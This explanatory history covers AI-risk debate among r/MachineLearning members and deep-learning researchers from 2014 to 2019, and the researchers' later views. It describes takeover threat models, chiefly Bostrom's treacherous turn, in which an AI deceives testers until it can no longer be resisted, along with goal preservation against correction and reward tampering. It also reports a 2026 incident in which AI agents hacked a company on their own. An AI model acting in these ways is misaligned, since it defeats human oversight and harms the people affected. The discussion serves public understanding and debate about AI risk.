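# r/MachineLearning practitioners' attitudes to AI risk, 2014 to 2019

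## The forum and the warnings it was reacting to

r/MachineLearning is a forum on the website Reddit for people who study or work on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that someone wrote by hand. Reddit consists of thousands of such forums, or subreddits, each with its own subject and subscribers. Between 2014 and 2019 members of this one argued, on and off, about whether advanced AI could become dangerous. They put the question to well-known researchers and reacted to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. In 2019 they disputed the decision of OpenAI, an AI laboratory, to hold back the full version of its text generator GPT-2. OpenAI withheld the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever has them run it. It chose a staged release, publishing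 smaller versions first and larger ones later, with time between them to watch for harm.

The forum is relevant to the history of the AI risk debate because it attracted practitioners (people who do machine learning research or engineering), whereas most of the famous warnings of 2014 and 2015 came from people who did neither.

### Who was there

In a 2019 list of subreddits worth following, Analytics India Magazine described r/MachineLearning as a place exclusively for "research-oriented AI enthusiasts". It is hard to say more precisely who the members are, because they write under pseudonyms and nobody checks their credentials. A commenter who claims ten years in the field may be a student in a first course.

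The only figures for the forum's growth in these years come from a third party, the Hive Index, whose *About r/MachineLearning* lists 11,000 new members in 2014, 19,000 in 2015, 34,000 in 2016, 106,000 in 2017, 338,000 in 2018 and 335,000 in 2019. If these figures are roughly right, about four fifths of the people who joined in those six years did so in the last two. In that case, the members who argued about GPT-2 in 2019 were largely different people from those who questioned researchers in 2014, and a change of tone between the two dates need not mean that anybody changed their mind.

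A subscriber count is also a poor guide to how many people take part. ARRG's *How Reddit Grows*, from the University of Alabama, likens subscribers to the audience of a traditional medium. On r/ChatGPT, a much younger subreddit, *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) counted 89,346 people who had posted, with a median of one post each, and the number of posts did not rise with the number of subscribers. Saskia Metzler's dissertation on online communities, by contrast, found that a small group of members always produced most of the activity. r/MachineLearning could have followed either pattern. In both, participants select themselves, and people with strong feelings about a question like AI risk are presumably the most likely to post.

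The forum's own rules may have filtered the discussion further. Notifier's *Subreddits Similar To* reproduces a recent description of r/MachineLearning that directs talk of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's) to r/singularity. It is unclear whether the moderators had a similar policy before 2020, but if they did, the members most interested in AGI would have done much of their talking about it elsewhere.

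### How votes decide what readers see

A thread begins when a member posts a link, a question or a piece of text. Others comment and reply to one another, and anyone with an account can vote a post or comment up or down. Reddit ranks threads by one formula and comments by another, both based on these votes.

Reddit ranks threads by age and net score, which is upvotes minus downvotes. According to MIT ODL's *Sorting*, which documents Reddit's code, a thread needs ten times the net score for every 12.5 hours of age to stay level with a newer one. Richard Mills, who studied Reddit's voting for a thesis at Lancaster University, points out that a post with 100 upvotes and 90 downvotes ranks level with a post of the same age that has ten upvotes and no downvotes. The ranking therefore doesn't distinguish a thread that divided its readers from one that a few people liked.

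For comments, Reddit introduced a ranking in October 2009 that it labels "best". Randall Munroe, who draws the webcomic xkcd, explained it in a guest post that Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) quotes, and the method goes back to Evan Miller, in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*. The idea is to treat the votes so far as a sample of the votes that everyone would cast, and to rank each comment by a cautious estimate of its share of upvotes. The estimate is the lower bound of the Wilson confidence interval. For a comment with n votes, of which a share p are upvotes:

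score = [ p + z²/(2n) − z·√( p(1−p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

The constant z sets the degree of caution. *The confidence sort in pure Python (from Reddit's codebase)* (amix, 2016) gives it as about 1.28, which corresponds to 90% confidence that the true share lies above the bound, although Mills and others describe the system as using 95%. For a comment with 10 votes for and none against, p is 1 and n is 10. The numerator is then 1 and the denominator about 1.16, so the score is about 0.86. A comment with 60 votes for and 40 against scores about 0.54, even though its net score of 20 is twice as high. The first comment therefore ranks above the second, and the top of a page will tend to look more unanimous than the readership is.

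Timing matters at least as much as the formula. Mills tracked 6,652 comments on 46 busy threads of the politics subreddit in July 2012 and found that early comments kept a strong advantage. After roughly the first half hour, a comment's rank seldom changed much, and when it did, it usually fell. Single Lunch's *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) attributes this to a feedback loop in which late comments sit too far down the page for enough people to see them and cast the about 25 votes a comment needs before its score settles near its true value.

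Mills also noticed that popular threads about politics, world news and science often had a top comment attacking the post. Perhaps different people vote on posts and on comments, or many people vote on a headline without reading further, but Mills could not tell from his data. A popular thread about Musk with a scornful top comment is therefore compatible with almost any spread of opinion among the forum's members. Few members vote anyway, as one of the forum's most popular projects of 2019, according to Fritz AI, had 913 upvotes, while the Hive Index counted more than half a million people who had joined since the start of 2013.

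An AMA ("ask me anything") uses the same voting system. A guest opens a thread, members post questions as comments and vote on them, and the guest is supposed to answer the highest-ranked questions. Mills followed 42 prominent AMAs in October 2012 on r/IAmA, a subreddit devoted to them. Guests replied to 82% of the questions that held the top rank at some point, and to 43% of those whose best rank was between 21st and 30th. The replies themselves may explain some of that gap, since questions gained votes once the guest had replied. Guests can still pass over awkward questions, and a session that never mentions AI risk may only mean that nobody asked about it. But guests answer under their own names, which makes their answers better evidence of what a practitioner thought than anything in the anonymous comments.

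This account of the forum relies on write-ups from the time and on threads as other people quoted them. Journalists and bloggers picked out what struck them, usually a famous guest's answer or a sharp exchange, and left out the rest of the thread. These sources therefore don't show how many members shared a view, what the replies further down were like, or whether a quoted comment was typical.

### Bostrom's argument

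Much of the arguing was about one book. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, considered what would follow if someone built a system that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. His worry was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher John Danaher set out the core of the case in numbered premises on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), and Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, mapped it chapter by chapter. It goes roughly like this:

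1. Intelligence and goals can vary independently. This is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, had already defended. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and he thinks nearly any amount of it could go with nearly any final goal. One of his examples is a mind that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.
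2. Some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal (the instrumental convergence thesis). The sand-counter will count more sand if it still exists next year, if nobody has rewritten its goal, and if it has more matter and energy to work with. It needs no fear of death for this, and no lust for power.
3. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody could stop it.
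4. Human bodies contain usable atoms, and human life depends on many more resources that such a system could put to other uses.
5. So the first superintelligence could have both the power and a reason to do things that lead to human extinction.

Danaher states the conclusion as a claim about what could happen. Betz's stronger version makes catastrophe a "plausible default outcome". That version also requires believing, as Bostrom did, that the designers would probably get the goal wrong. The orthogonality thesis alone does not establish this, since it only concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) compares Bostrom's superintelligence to a genie that does what people asked for when they would have wished for something else. Brundage quotes Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, who imagined that an AI instructed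 to keep humans "safe and happy" might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

Whether one system could pull so far ahead depends on speed. Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on the book, *Superintelligence 6*, give Bostrom's simple model:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to make smarter. Once the system is good enough at AI research to work on itself, the effort grows with its intelligence. If effort is proportional to intelligence, the equation gives exponential growth when recalcitrance stays constant and linear growth when recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence. The hypothesis that self-improvement would make an AI far more capable very quickly is called the intelligence explosion.

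Bostrom distinguished a slow takeoff, lasting decades or centuries, from a moderate one lasting months or years and a fast one lasting minutes to days. If people discover halfway through a takeoff that they gave the system the wrong goal, they have time to respond in a slow one but almost none in a fast one. Bostrom did not rule out a slow takeoff, but he thought the faster ones deserved serious attention. Several critics, including the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, found that judgment too confident.

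An engineer's natural reply is to test the system in a confined setting before releasing it. Bostrom answers with what he calls the treacherous turn. A sufficiently intelligent system with bad goals would see that good behaviour during testing is the way to get released, so it would behave well until humans could no longer resist it. Danaher granted that this was conceivable but thought that accepting it had a serious drawback, because it seems to imply that no amount of good behaviour could ever rule the danger out. That implication would probably be hard to accept for people who work by running tests and looking at the scores.

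### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Many people met these ideas in a much shorter article, which the physicist Stephen Hawking published in early May 2014 with two other physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last (The Independent, *Stephen Hawking*). They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell had a stake in this, since they sat on the advisory board of one such institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (Moss, 2014). Still, with Russell as a co-author, the warning came partly from inside the field.

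The four also wrote in the article that the impact of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all, a distinction that later arguments often blurred. Misuse risk is harm from people using an AI system for bad ends, whereas Bostrom's argument concerns a system that pursues the wrong goals even if its owners are decent.

Musk, who ran the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, was blunter. In August 2014 he speculated on Twitter that AI could be "potentially more dangerous than nukes", a remark that Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk* mentioned two months later. On 24 October, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" and said that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", as Kedmey (2014) reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning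 the demon'*. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) quotes the full sentence about the existential threat, in which Musk said he was guessing and used the word "probably", qualifications that the headlines left out.

Hawking spoke again on 2 December 2014, saying in an interview that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" because it would redesign itself ever faster while humans evolve slowly. The BBC reported the interview in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, which also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected people to stay in charge "for a decently long time".

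In January 2015 the warnings reached Reddit directly. Musk told a question-and-answer session there that "the timeframe is not immediate, but we should be concerned", as quoted in TheBlaze's *Billionaire Elon Musk warned that humanity should be concerned about this* (2015). On 28 January a user asked Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, in his own AMA, how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be and whether encrypting all internet traffic might protect people from it. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* prints the exchange. Gates did not address encryption, but he placed himself "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected that machines would first take over many jobs without being superintelligent, which he thought could go well, and that the danger would come "a few decades after that". He added that he did not understand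 why some people were unconcerned. The Fiscal Times' *Bill Gates Worried About Rise Machines* (2015) traced his and Musk's shared concern to Bostrom's work.

Neither man, then, was telling Reddit that the software of 2015 was about to turn against people. Brundage complained that newspaper rebuttals kept missing this by listing what current AI could not do. The claim was that highly intelligent systems might be decades away, but that keeping them safe was still hard enough to justify serious research now.

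That October, Tegmark (2015), in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, reprinted the answers from Hawking's own Reddit AMA. In one exchange, the two sides came surprisingly close. A questioner who claimed to teach AI and machine learning described having "The Terminator Conversation" with every class. The teacher thought the dangers were overblown and the real problem was unpredictable behaviour in rare cases, as with any complicated code that nobody fully understands. In the teacher's account, the software had no motives and was only ruthlessly optimizing a function that people had written. Hawking agreed that the media had misrepresented him and answered that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". Bostrom's argument starts from more or less the same idea, a system that ruthlessly optimizes what someone wrote down. The teacher and Hawking seem to have differed mainly over how capable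 such a system might become.

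## The guest sessions with deep learning researchers, 2014 to 2015

Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Jürgen Schmidhuber, four leading deep learning researchers, held AMAs on r/MachineLearning between early 2014 and March 2015. Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, and in those years it was rapidly becoming the dominant approach to speech and image recognition. Most of the questions were technical. Only LeCun and Schmidhuber are on record as answering questions about the dangers of advanced AI, and they gave largely different reasons for not being alarmed.

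### LeCun

LeCun's session took place on 15 May 2014, shortly after Hawking's article and before Musk's remark about nukes. He had just become director of AI research at Facebook, according to *Reddit AMA with Yann Lecun* (2014). The selection in FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA* is mostly about network design, mathematics and physics, and omits risk. In it, he told readers not to be fooled by anyone who claimed to have a solution to artificial general intelligence, and to ask such people for their error rates on MNIST or ImageNet, two standard tests of image recognition.

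Two members raised the subject of danger. One asked LeCun for his biggest hopes and fears about AI. He answered that societies would have to come up with guidelines and safety measures against misuse, as they had for nuclear technology and biotechnology. But he wrote that AI "will not happen one day out of the blue". He expected it to come gradually, leaving time to think about how to deal with it, and to be about as disruptive as indoor plumbing, vaccines, the car or the internet.

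The other member asked whether work on Friendly AI was premature or worth the time. Friendly AI was the attempt to design AI whose goals stay compatible with human welfare, and its best-known advocate was Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. LeCun replied that machines capable of threatening humanity's survival were "still very, very far" away, so there was time. He added that "it's a problem we have to take very seriously".

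LeCun claimed here that dangerous machines are distant and that they will arrive gradually. The second claim is the stronger objection to Bostrom's argument, because a distant danger can still arrive suddenly. If progress is gradual, people can watch weaker systems fail and fix what went wrong before stronger ones exist. LeCun gave no reason in these answers for expecting AI to develop gradually. His comparisons don't settle the question, because plumbing could never have wiped people out and nuclear technology needed treaties and inspectors.

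By January 2015 LeCun sounded less patient. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) quoted him calling Musk's comparison with nukes "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted" and stressing that intelligence and autonomy are different things. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) reprinted another part of his reply, about people who had asked what would stop a benevolent superintelligence from reprogramming itself and removing its safeguards. He observed that most of them were not AI researchers or even computer scientists.

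That answer is a comment on the people asking, and a better one was available. Bostrom himself argues that a system has reason to protect its final goal from change, so a truly benevolent system would want to stay benevolent. The difficulty is making it benevolent in the first place. A system has no such reason to preserve a safeguard that merely stops it from doing what it wants.

LeCun still argues that AI progress is gradual. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction (Park Ji-eun, 2026, *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"*, in Korean). He said AI advances step by step in many different fields, so no superhuman system could suddenly appear and dominate people. He no longer speaks of a problem "we have to take very seriously". LeCun, who has since left Facebook's parent company Meta and founded AMI Labs, told Forlini (2026, *AI 'godfather'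 Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*) that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

Forlini also asked about a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, acting on their own, hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test their systems. He may well be right about the cause, but gradual progress only helps if developers learn from early failures, and LeCun complained in the same interview that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity.

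LeCun expects machines to match humans in every domain eventually, after a few conceptual breakthroughs. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he compared scientists working with future AI to advisers with doctoral students, except that a student is supposed to become autonomous. Even if the machines were better researchers, he said, "we will still be their boss", because people use such tools to help themselves. This is a reason for people to want to stay in charge, but it doesn't explain how they would do so.

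### Schmidhuber

Schmidhuber worked in Switzerland, where his research groups had developed LSTM, a type of neural network that companies were using for speech recognition and translation. His AMA began on 4 March 2015, and he kept answering questions for days. According to the introduction, his main ambition since the age of about 15 had been to build an optimal scientist through self-improving AI, then retire.

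A member asked Juergen Schmidhuber for his view of the threat from superintelligence. According to FastML's *Juergen Schmidhuber's answers from the Reddit AMA*, he guessed that there was "no lasting way of controlling systems much smarter than humans" if they pursued their own goals and were curious and creative. This guess was close to Bostrom's view. Schmidhuber nevertheless hoped there would not be too many conflicts between the systems' goals and human ones.

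He argued that everyone is most interested in those they can compete or collaborate with, as politicians are in other politicians and goats in other goats. Very smart AIs would therefore be interested mostly in each other, just as humans are interested in humans and not in ants. He added that people are much smarter than ants but do not exterminate them, "except for the few that invade our homes", and estimated that all the ants still weighed about as much as all the people.

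He argued that the AIs would also have better places to go. Humans live in a thin, oxygen-rich layer around one planet, and oxygen makes many robots rust. Earth gets less than a billionth of the sun's light, while the asteroid belt contains material for countless robot factories. He asked why advanced robots should care much for "our puny territory".

Humans kill ants that invade their homes or otherwise get in the way, and humans decide what counts as in the way. Someone who builds a house over an anthill has nothing against ants and may not know they are there. Ants survive this as a group because there are thousands of species in many habitats, and because humans haven't found a use for all that land. Humans are a single species that needs farmland, fresh water and a fairly narrow range of temperatures, so it might take much less to wipe them out.

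Yudkowsky made a similar point in a podcast interview summarized in *Forget woke chatbots*, noting that Earth can radiate only a limited amount of heat. If AI systems kept building fusion plants and computing centres, he said, "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense". This would happen even if the machines had no interest in humans.

I find no comparable problem with Schmidhuber's figures for space, and they help him more than the ants do.

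If Earth gets so little of the sunlight, AIs spread across the solar system would lose almost nothing by leaving it alone. But they would have to start on Earth and build their first factories and rockets from what is here. AIs that cared about people even slightly would accept the small loss from sparing Earth, while indifferent ones would have no reason to. The argument therefore works only if the AIs care a little, whereas the ant comparison was meant to show that indifference is enough.

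Schmidhuber had also given reasons to expect conflict. Another member quoted an older statement of his, that all attempts to make sure there will be only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed", and that once somebody published a workable recipe for self-improving AI, many users would give their systems goals that partly conflicted with those of humans. The same passage appears in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, an email interview from 2011 or earlier, where he added that physical laws and the availability of resources would decide which AIs multiplied and became dominant. An AI that spared Earth in such a contest would leave resources for its rivals.

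The member asked whether it would be better not to publish such a recipe. Schmidhuber didn't really answer, replying that the biggest threat to humans would, as always, come from other humans, mostly because they have similar goals and so come into conflict. But an AI that pursues its owner's goals, such as money or territory, would also have goals similar to those of other humans.

Schmidhuber was more cautious in a third answer, preserved in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He wrote that Stuart Russell's concerns about AI "seem reasonable" and considered whether his own Gödel machine might help. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its code only after proving that the change is good according to its initial utility function, the formula that defines its goal. Its builder therefore has a chance to set it on the right path at the beginning. But other people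 could build Gödel machines with different utility functions, and the machines would compete. He seems to have thought that nobody could shape all of them.

His later statements are just as expansive. In quotations collected by organism.earth, he expects AIs to spread through the galaxy and then the visible universe, in a way humans "won't be able to follow". In another interview he argued that superintelligent AI scientists would be fascinated by their own origins and would want to protect life. That would give them some reason to care, which the ant argument lacks. But he is guessing what such machines would find interesting, and they could preserve a species without leaving it free.

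### Hinton

Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto who also worked part-time at Google, held his AMA in November 2014. Two KDnuggets write-ups, *Geoff Hinton AMA* and *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything*, cover his answers about the brain, the design of image-recognition networks and his own career. Neither mentions a question about risk, though someone may have asked one further down the thread.

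Hinton's answers show that he expected rapid progress, but they do not reveal whether it worried him. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had built a network called the Neural Turing Machine that could learn to sort. Hinton wrote that this was the first time he had believed deep learning would do "real reasoning in the not too distant future". He added that he would be disappointed if, in five years' time, no system could watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened.

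Years later, in remarks that Fortune published, he said that researchers choose their work out of curiosity about particular problems, such as how to make a computer recognize things in images, and do not start from the question of humanity's future. The questions in the write-ups of his AMA fit that description well.

*Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* recounts that Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak openly about the risks. He now sees a 10% to 20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next few decades. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that this figure was "not grounded on science". Constantin (2026), *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports Hinton's reply that he was pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The bus comparison is sensible for anyone who accepts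 the 10%, but Huang was objecting to where the number came from.

*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports an interview in which Hinton gave more of his reasoning. If someone asked an AI to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide, he said, a moderately intelligent system might conclude that it should get rid of people, while a really smart one would realize that nobody had meant that. But he thought even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from humans, "because that's the way to get stuff done". This is also a reply to Schmidhuber, since a system could push people aside to get things done without finding them interesting.

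### Bengio

Bengio, of the University of Montreal, held his AMA in early 2014, before Hawking's article and Bostrom's book came out. No published account of it seems to exist, so it is unclear whether anyone asked him about risk. He gave his views over the next two years in interviews with journalists.

In January 2015 Popular Science asked Bengio about Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. The magazine reported that he addressed the present "without slamming the door on the future unknown". But the article concluded that genuine AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence sneaking up on them, "now or in the future", a stronger claim than the one it attributed to Bengio.

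Bengio went into more detail a year later in an interview with Knight (2016), *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*. When Knight asked about the idea that AI could start improving itself and become hard to control, Bengio answered, "It's not how AI is built these days." He said a machine did improve itself by working through millions of examples, but only very slowly and in very specialized ways. That was a fair description of the methods of 2016, but the intelligence explosion is a hypothesis about systems that can do AI research, and nobody had such a system yet.

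Bengio also thought people were underestimating how much science remained to be done. Machines still depended on humans to label their training images, and they did not understand language. His standard for understanding was that a machine could read a paragraph and give reasonable answers to any question about it, and he said "we are still far from that". For the foreseeable future he worried more about job losses and misuse, such as bad military applications and manipulative advertising. But he answered "Absolutely" when Knight asked whether it was still important to think about the eventual consequences of AI.

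Bengio's opinion may already have been shifting. David Krueger, a doctoral student in his laboratory, commented under a post by V_V (2016) on the discussion site LessWrong, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, that he had discussed the issue with Bengio several times and that Bengio "has moved on this issue". Krueger thought the same of LeCun and of Andrew Ng, another prominent sceptic, but did not say how far any of them had moved.

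Bengio publicly changed his position in April 2023, when he explained why he had signed an open letter calling for AI development to slow down. He said he probably would not have signed it a year earlier, but an "unexpected acceleration" in progress had changed his opinion. A year later, he believed superhuman AI could arrive within two decades or "even the next few years", according to University Affairs' *‘We haven’t yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024).

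In January 2026 Yoshua Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his research pointed to a technical solution. His non-profit, LawZero, is working on AI that models what is true and has no goals of its own. Yet in November he had given the warning quoted in the title of CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. The two statements are compatible, since a technical solution protects nobody until the companies that build the most capable models adopt it.

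### How soon, how controllable, how bad

In 2015, commentators were already grouping researchers by their views on AI risk. Marginal Revolution quoted LeCun and Ng, among others, to show that people in the field did not share Musk's fears. Slate Star Codex responded with a list of eminent researchers who expected superintelligence fairly soon, saw an extreme risk in it, or both. The list included Schmidhuber, even though he had told r/MachineLearning that he was an optimist.

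Schmidhuber is hard to place among the guests because they disagreed about more than one question. They differed on how soon very capable machines would come. LeCun and Bengio thought they were far off, while Schmidhuber expected that by 2035 a small portable device might have roughly the raw computing power of a human brain, though he admitted he had no idea what would follow. The guests also differed on whether people could stay in control of such machines. Schmidhuber thought they could not, at least not permanently, whereas LeCun expected gradual progress to give people time to work out how to do so.

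They also differed over whether losing control would be a disaster. LeCun's comparison with nuclear technology implies that it could be, but Schmidhuber thought humans might get along well enough as the ants of the solar system. Hinton now agrees with Schmidhuber that much smarter systems would tend to take control, and thinks they might kill everyone.

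## Reactions to Bostrom, Musk, OpenAI's founding and Concrete Problems

Practitioners' objections to the warnings are easier to trace outside r/MachineLearning than on it, because researchers made them under their own names in interviews and posts, or in response to a survey. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in May and June 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They asked, among other things, what people who worry about AI misunderstand. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), 74 researchers described a misunderstanding. The most common answer, given by 13 of them, was that people underestimate how far away AGI is at the current rate of progress.

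### "It is decades away"

LeCun made this objection in a half-joking Facebook post in February 2016, which *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprints. He wrote that the risk of an AI apocalypse, if there were any, would not arise "for another few decades". He added that robots could take over only after many stupid engineering mistakes, which he compared to building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off and no brakes. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered that "decades" was probably right and that he and Bostrom had been saying so all along.

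MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) argued for starting safety work early. It did not forecast AGI within a decade or two, but it estimated that making AGI safe would take "several decades of careful preparation". If dangerous AI is A years away and the safety work takes S years, the work has to begin within A − S years. If dangerous AI is 40 years away, for example, people can wait 30 years if the work takes ten, but only five if it takes 35. Since nobody knows A, waiting is only safe if some clear sign of danger appears at least S years ahead.

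Muehlhauser cited a survey in which the most-cited AI scientists' median answers were a 10% chance of AGI by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. If safety work takes 30 years, even work begun in 2014 would not finish until 2044. Linear interpolation between the survey's dates gives a chance of about 40% that AGI would arrive by then. For work begun in 2030, which would finish in 2060, the chance is about 70%.

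The 30-year figure is only an assumption, and nobody had a good way to estimate S. LeCun's car analogy suggests that he thought S was small, since engineers fit brakes as a routine part of building a car. Muehlhauser thought AGI safety would be harder than managing climate change. Their main disagreement was about the size of S, which can't be settled by knowing how far away AGI is.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell doubted that people would see the danger coming. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the extraction of atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This is a good example of an eminent expert being wrong, but Szilard had only an idea that day. Usable designs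 took several more years, so anyone who took the idea seriously had some warning.

A practitioner could also accept all this and still doubt that early work would be useful. In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander argued on Slate Star Codex for starting at once, and readers compared this to asking Alan Turing in 1945 to prevent computer hacking, when he might have advised people to lock up their punch cards. Alexander replied that some problems affect whole classes of systems, regardless of design. For instance, any system that learns by maximizing a reward could earn more reward by tampering with the reward signal than by doing its job. He was more than 95% confident that humanity, if it survived, would eventually build human-level AI, but only about 50% confident that useful safety research was already possible.

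In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, polled fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence on when superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", and he and Dafoe objected that Etzioni had not asked respondents about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked about one in a questionnaire of 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). By Dafoe and Russell's account, more than half of the highly cited researchers who replied to it saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out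 badly or extremely badly for humanity.

### "That is not how anyone builds AI"

Many others agreed with Bengio, who had responded to the idea of runaway self-improvement by saying that AI wasn't built that way. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, dismissed predictions of "computers suddenly waking up and turning on us" as "simply not realistic" (Polhemus, 2015, *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*). Musk had invested in an AI start-up, Vicarious, to keep an eye on the field. Popular Science asked the company what it was doing to guard against superintelligence and concluded that it was doing nothing.

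The part about waking up misses Bostrom's argument, as the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already pointed out. But the word "suddenly" is a fair challenge.

Alexander defended the idea of sudden AI progress with a thought experiment. He imagined a program as intelligent as a person, connected to a calculator and Wikipedia and given enough processors to run a hundred times faster. The program could solve a problem that takes a person a whole day in about fifteen minutes, and it could also work on improving itself. This assumes that the processors are available. If the first such program already needs the largest computer in the world, nobody can quickly make it a hundred times faster.

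Most of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed were unconvinced that machines would quickly become far better than humans, though they were less doubtful that it would happen eventually. Half thought it unlikely that automated research would speed up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years, and 29% thought it likely. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of matching them and, according to AI Impacts, a 50% chance within thirty years.

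David McAllester, a machine learning researcher in Chicago who took the long-term danger seriously, expected AI to advance slowly enough for experiments. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he wrote that the early stages of AGI would be safe and would make "an excellent test bed" for friendly AI. Alexander worried that the results might not carry over. He pointed out that the brain never evolved a defence against heroin, because for hundreds of millions of years no animal was clever enough to make any. An AI could likewise, without deceiving anyone, behave well at every level of capability people had tested and go wrong once it was capable enough to have new options.

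### "The people warning us don't build AI"

In July 2017 the machine learning researcher Pedro Domingos sided with Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg in a public quarrel with Musk about AI. "Many of us have tried to educate him," Domingos said of Musk, repeating what was already an old complaint (quoted in *the fearless side of the great debate*, 2017).

Alexander answered with his list of eminent researchers. Besides Russell and McAllester, it included Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which systems learn by trial and error from rewards. Sutton had told a conference that "if we make superintelligent slaves, then we will have superintelligent adversaries". The list disproves the claim that only outsiders were worried. But Alexander chose the names for their views, so the list cannot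 show how common those views were.

Who warned about AI risk may have mattered as much as their credentials. In 2017, Jeff Kaufman talked to machine learning researchers about reducing the risks from superintelligence. He wrote in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) that many did not know anyone was working on it. Those who did mostly associated it with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and MIRI. One researcher's low opinion of Yudkowsky extended to everything connected with him, and the researcher cited an old web page of Yudkowsky's as "clearly written by a crank". Yudkowsky had written the page in 2003, when he was 24, to describe the programmers he hoped to recruit. In it he said he was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful".

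When Kaufman first read the page, he thought somebody was parodying Yudkowsky. He doesn't say how many researchers he spoke to, and only one of them was this hostile. Still, someone with a doctorate in AI might understandably read that page and not go on to Bostrom's book. Domingos thought the people warning about AI knew too little about it, and at least one of those people had once thought that AI researchers had learned the wrong things.

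### "Doom feeds the hype"

Etzioni also complained that "doom-and-gloom predictions" tend to leave out AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell compared this to accusing nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of forgetting cheap electricity. They added that Bostrom himself expected enormous benefits if people succeeded in controlling AI.

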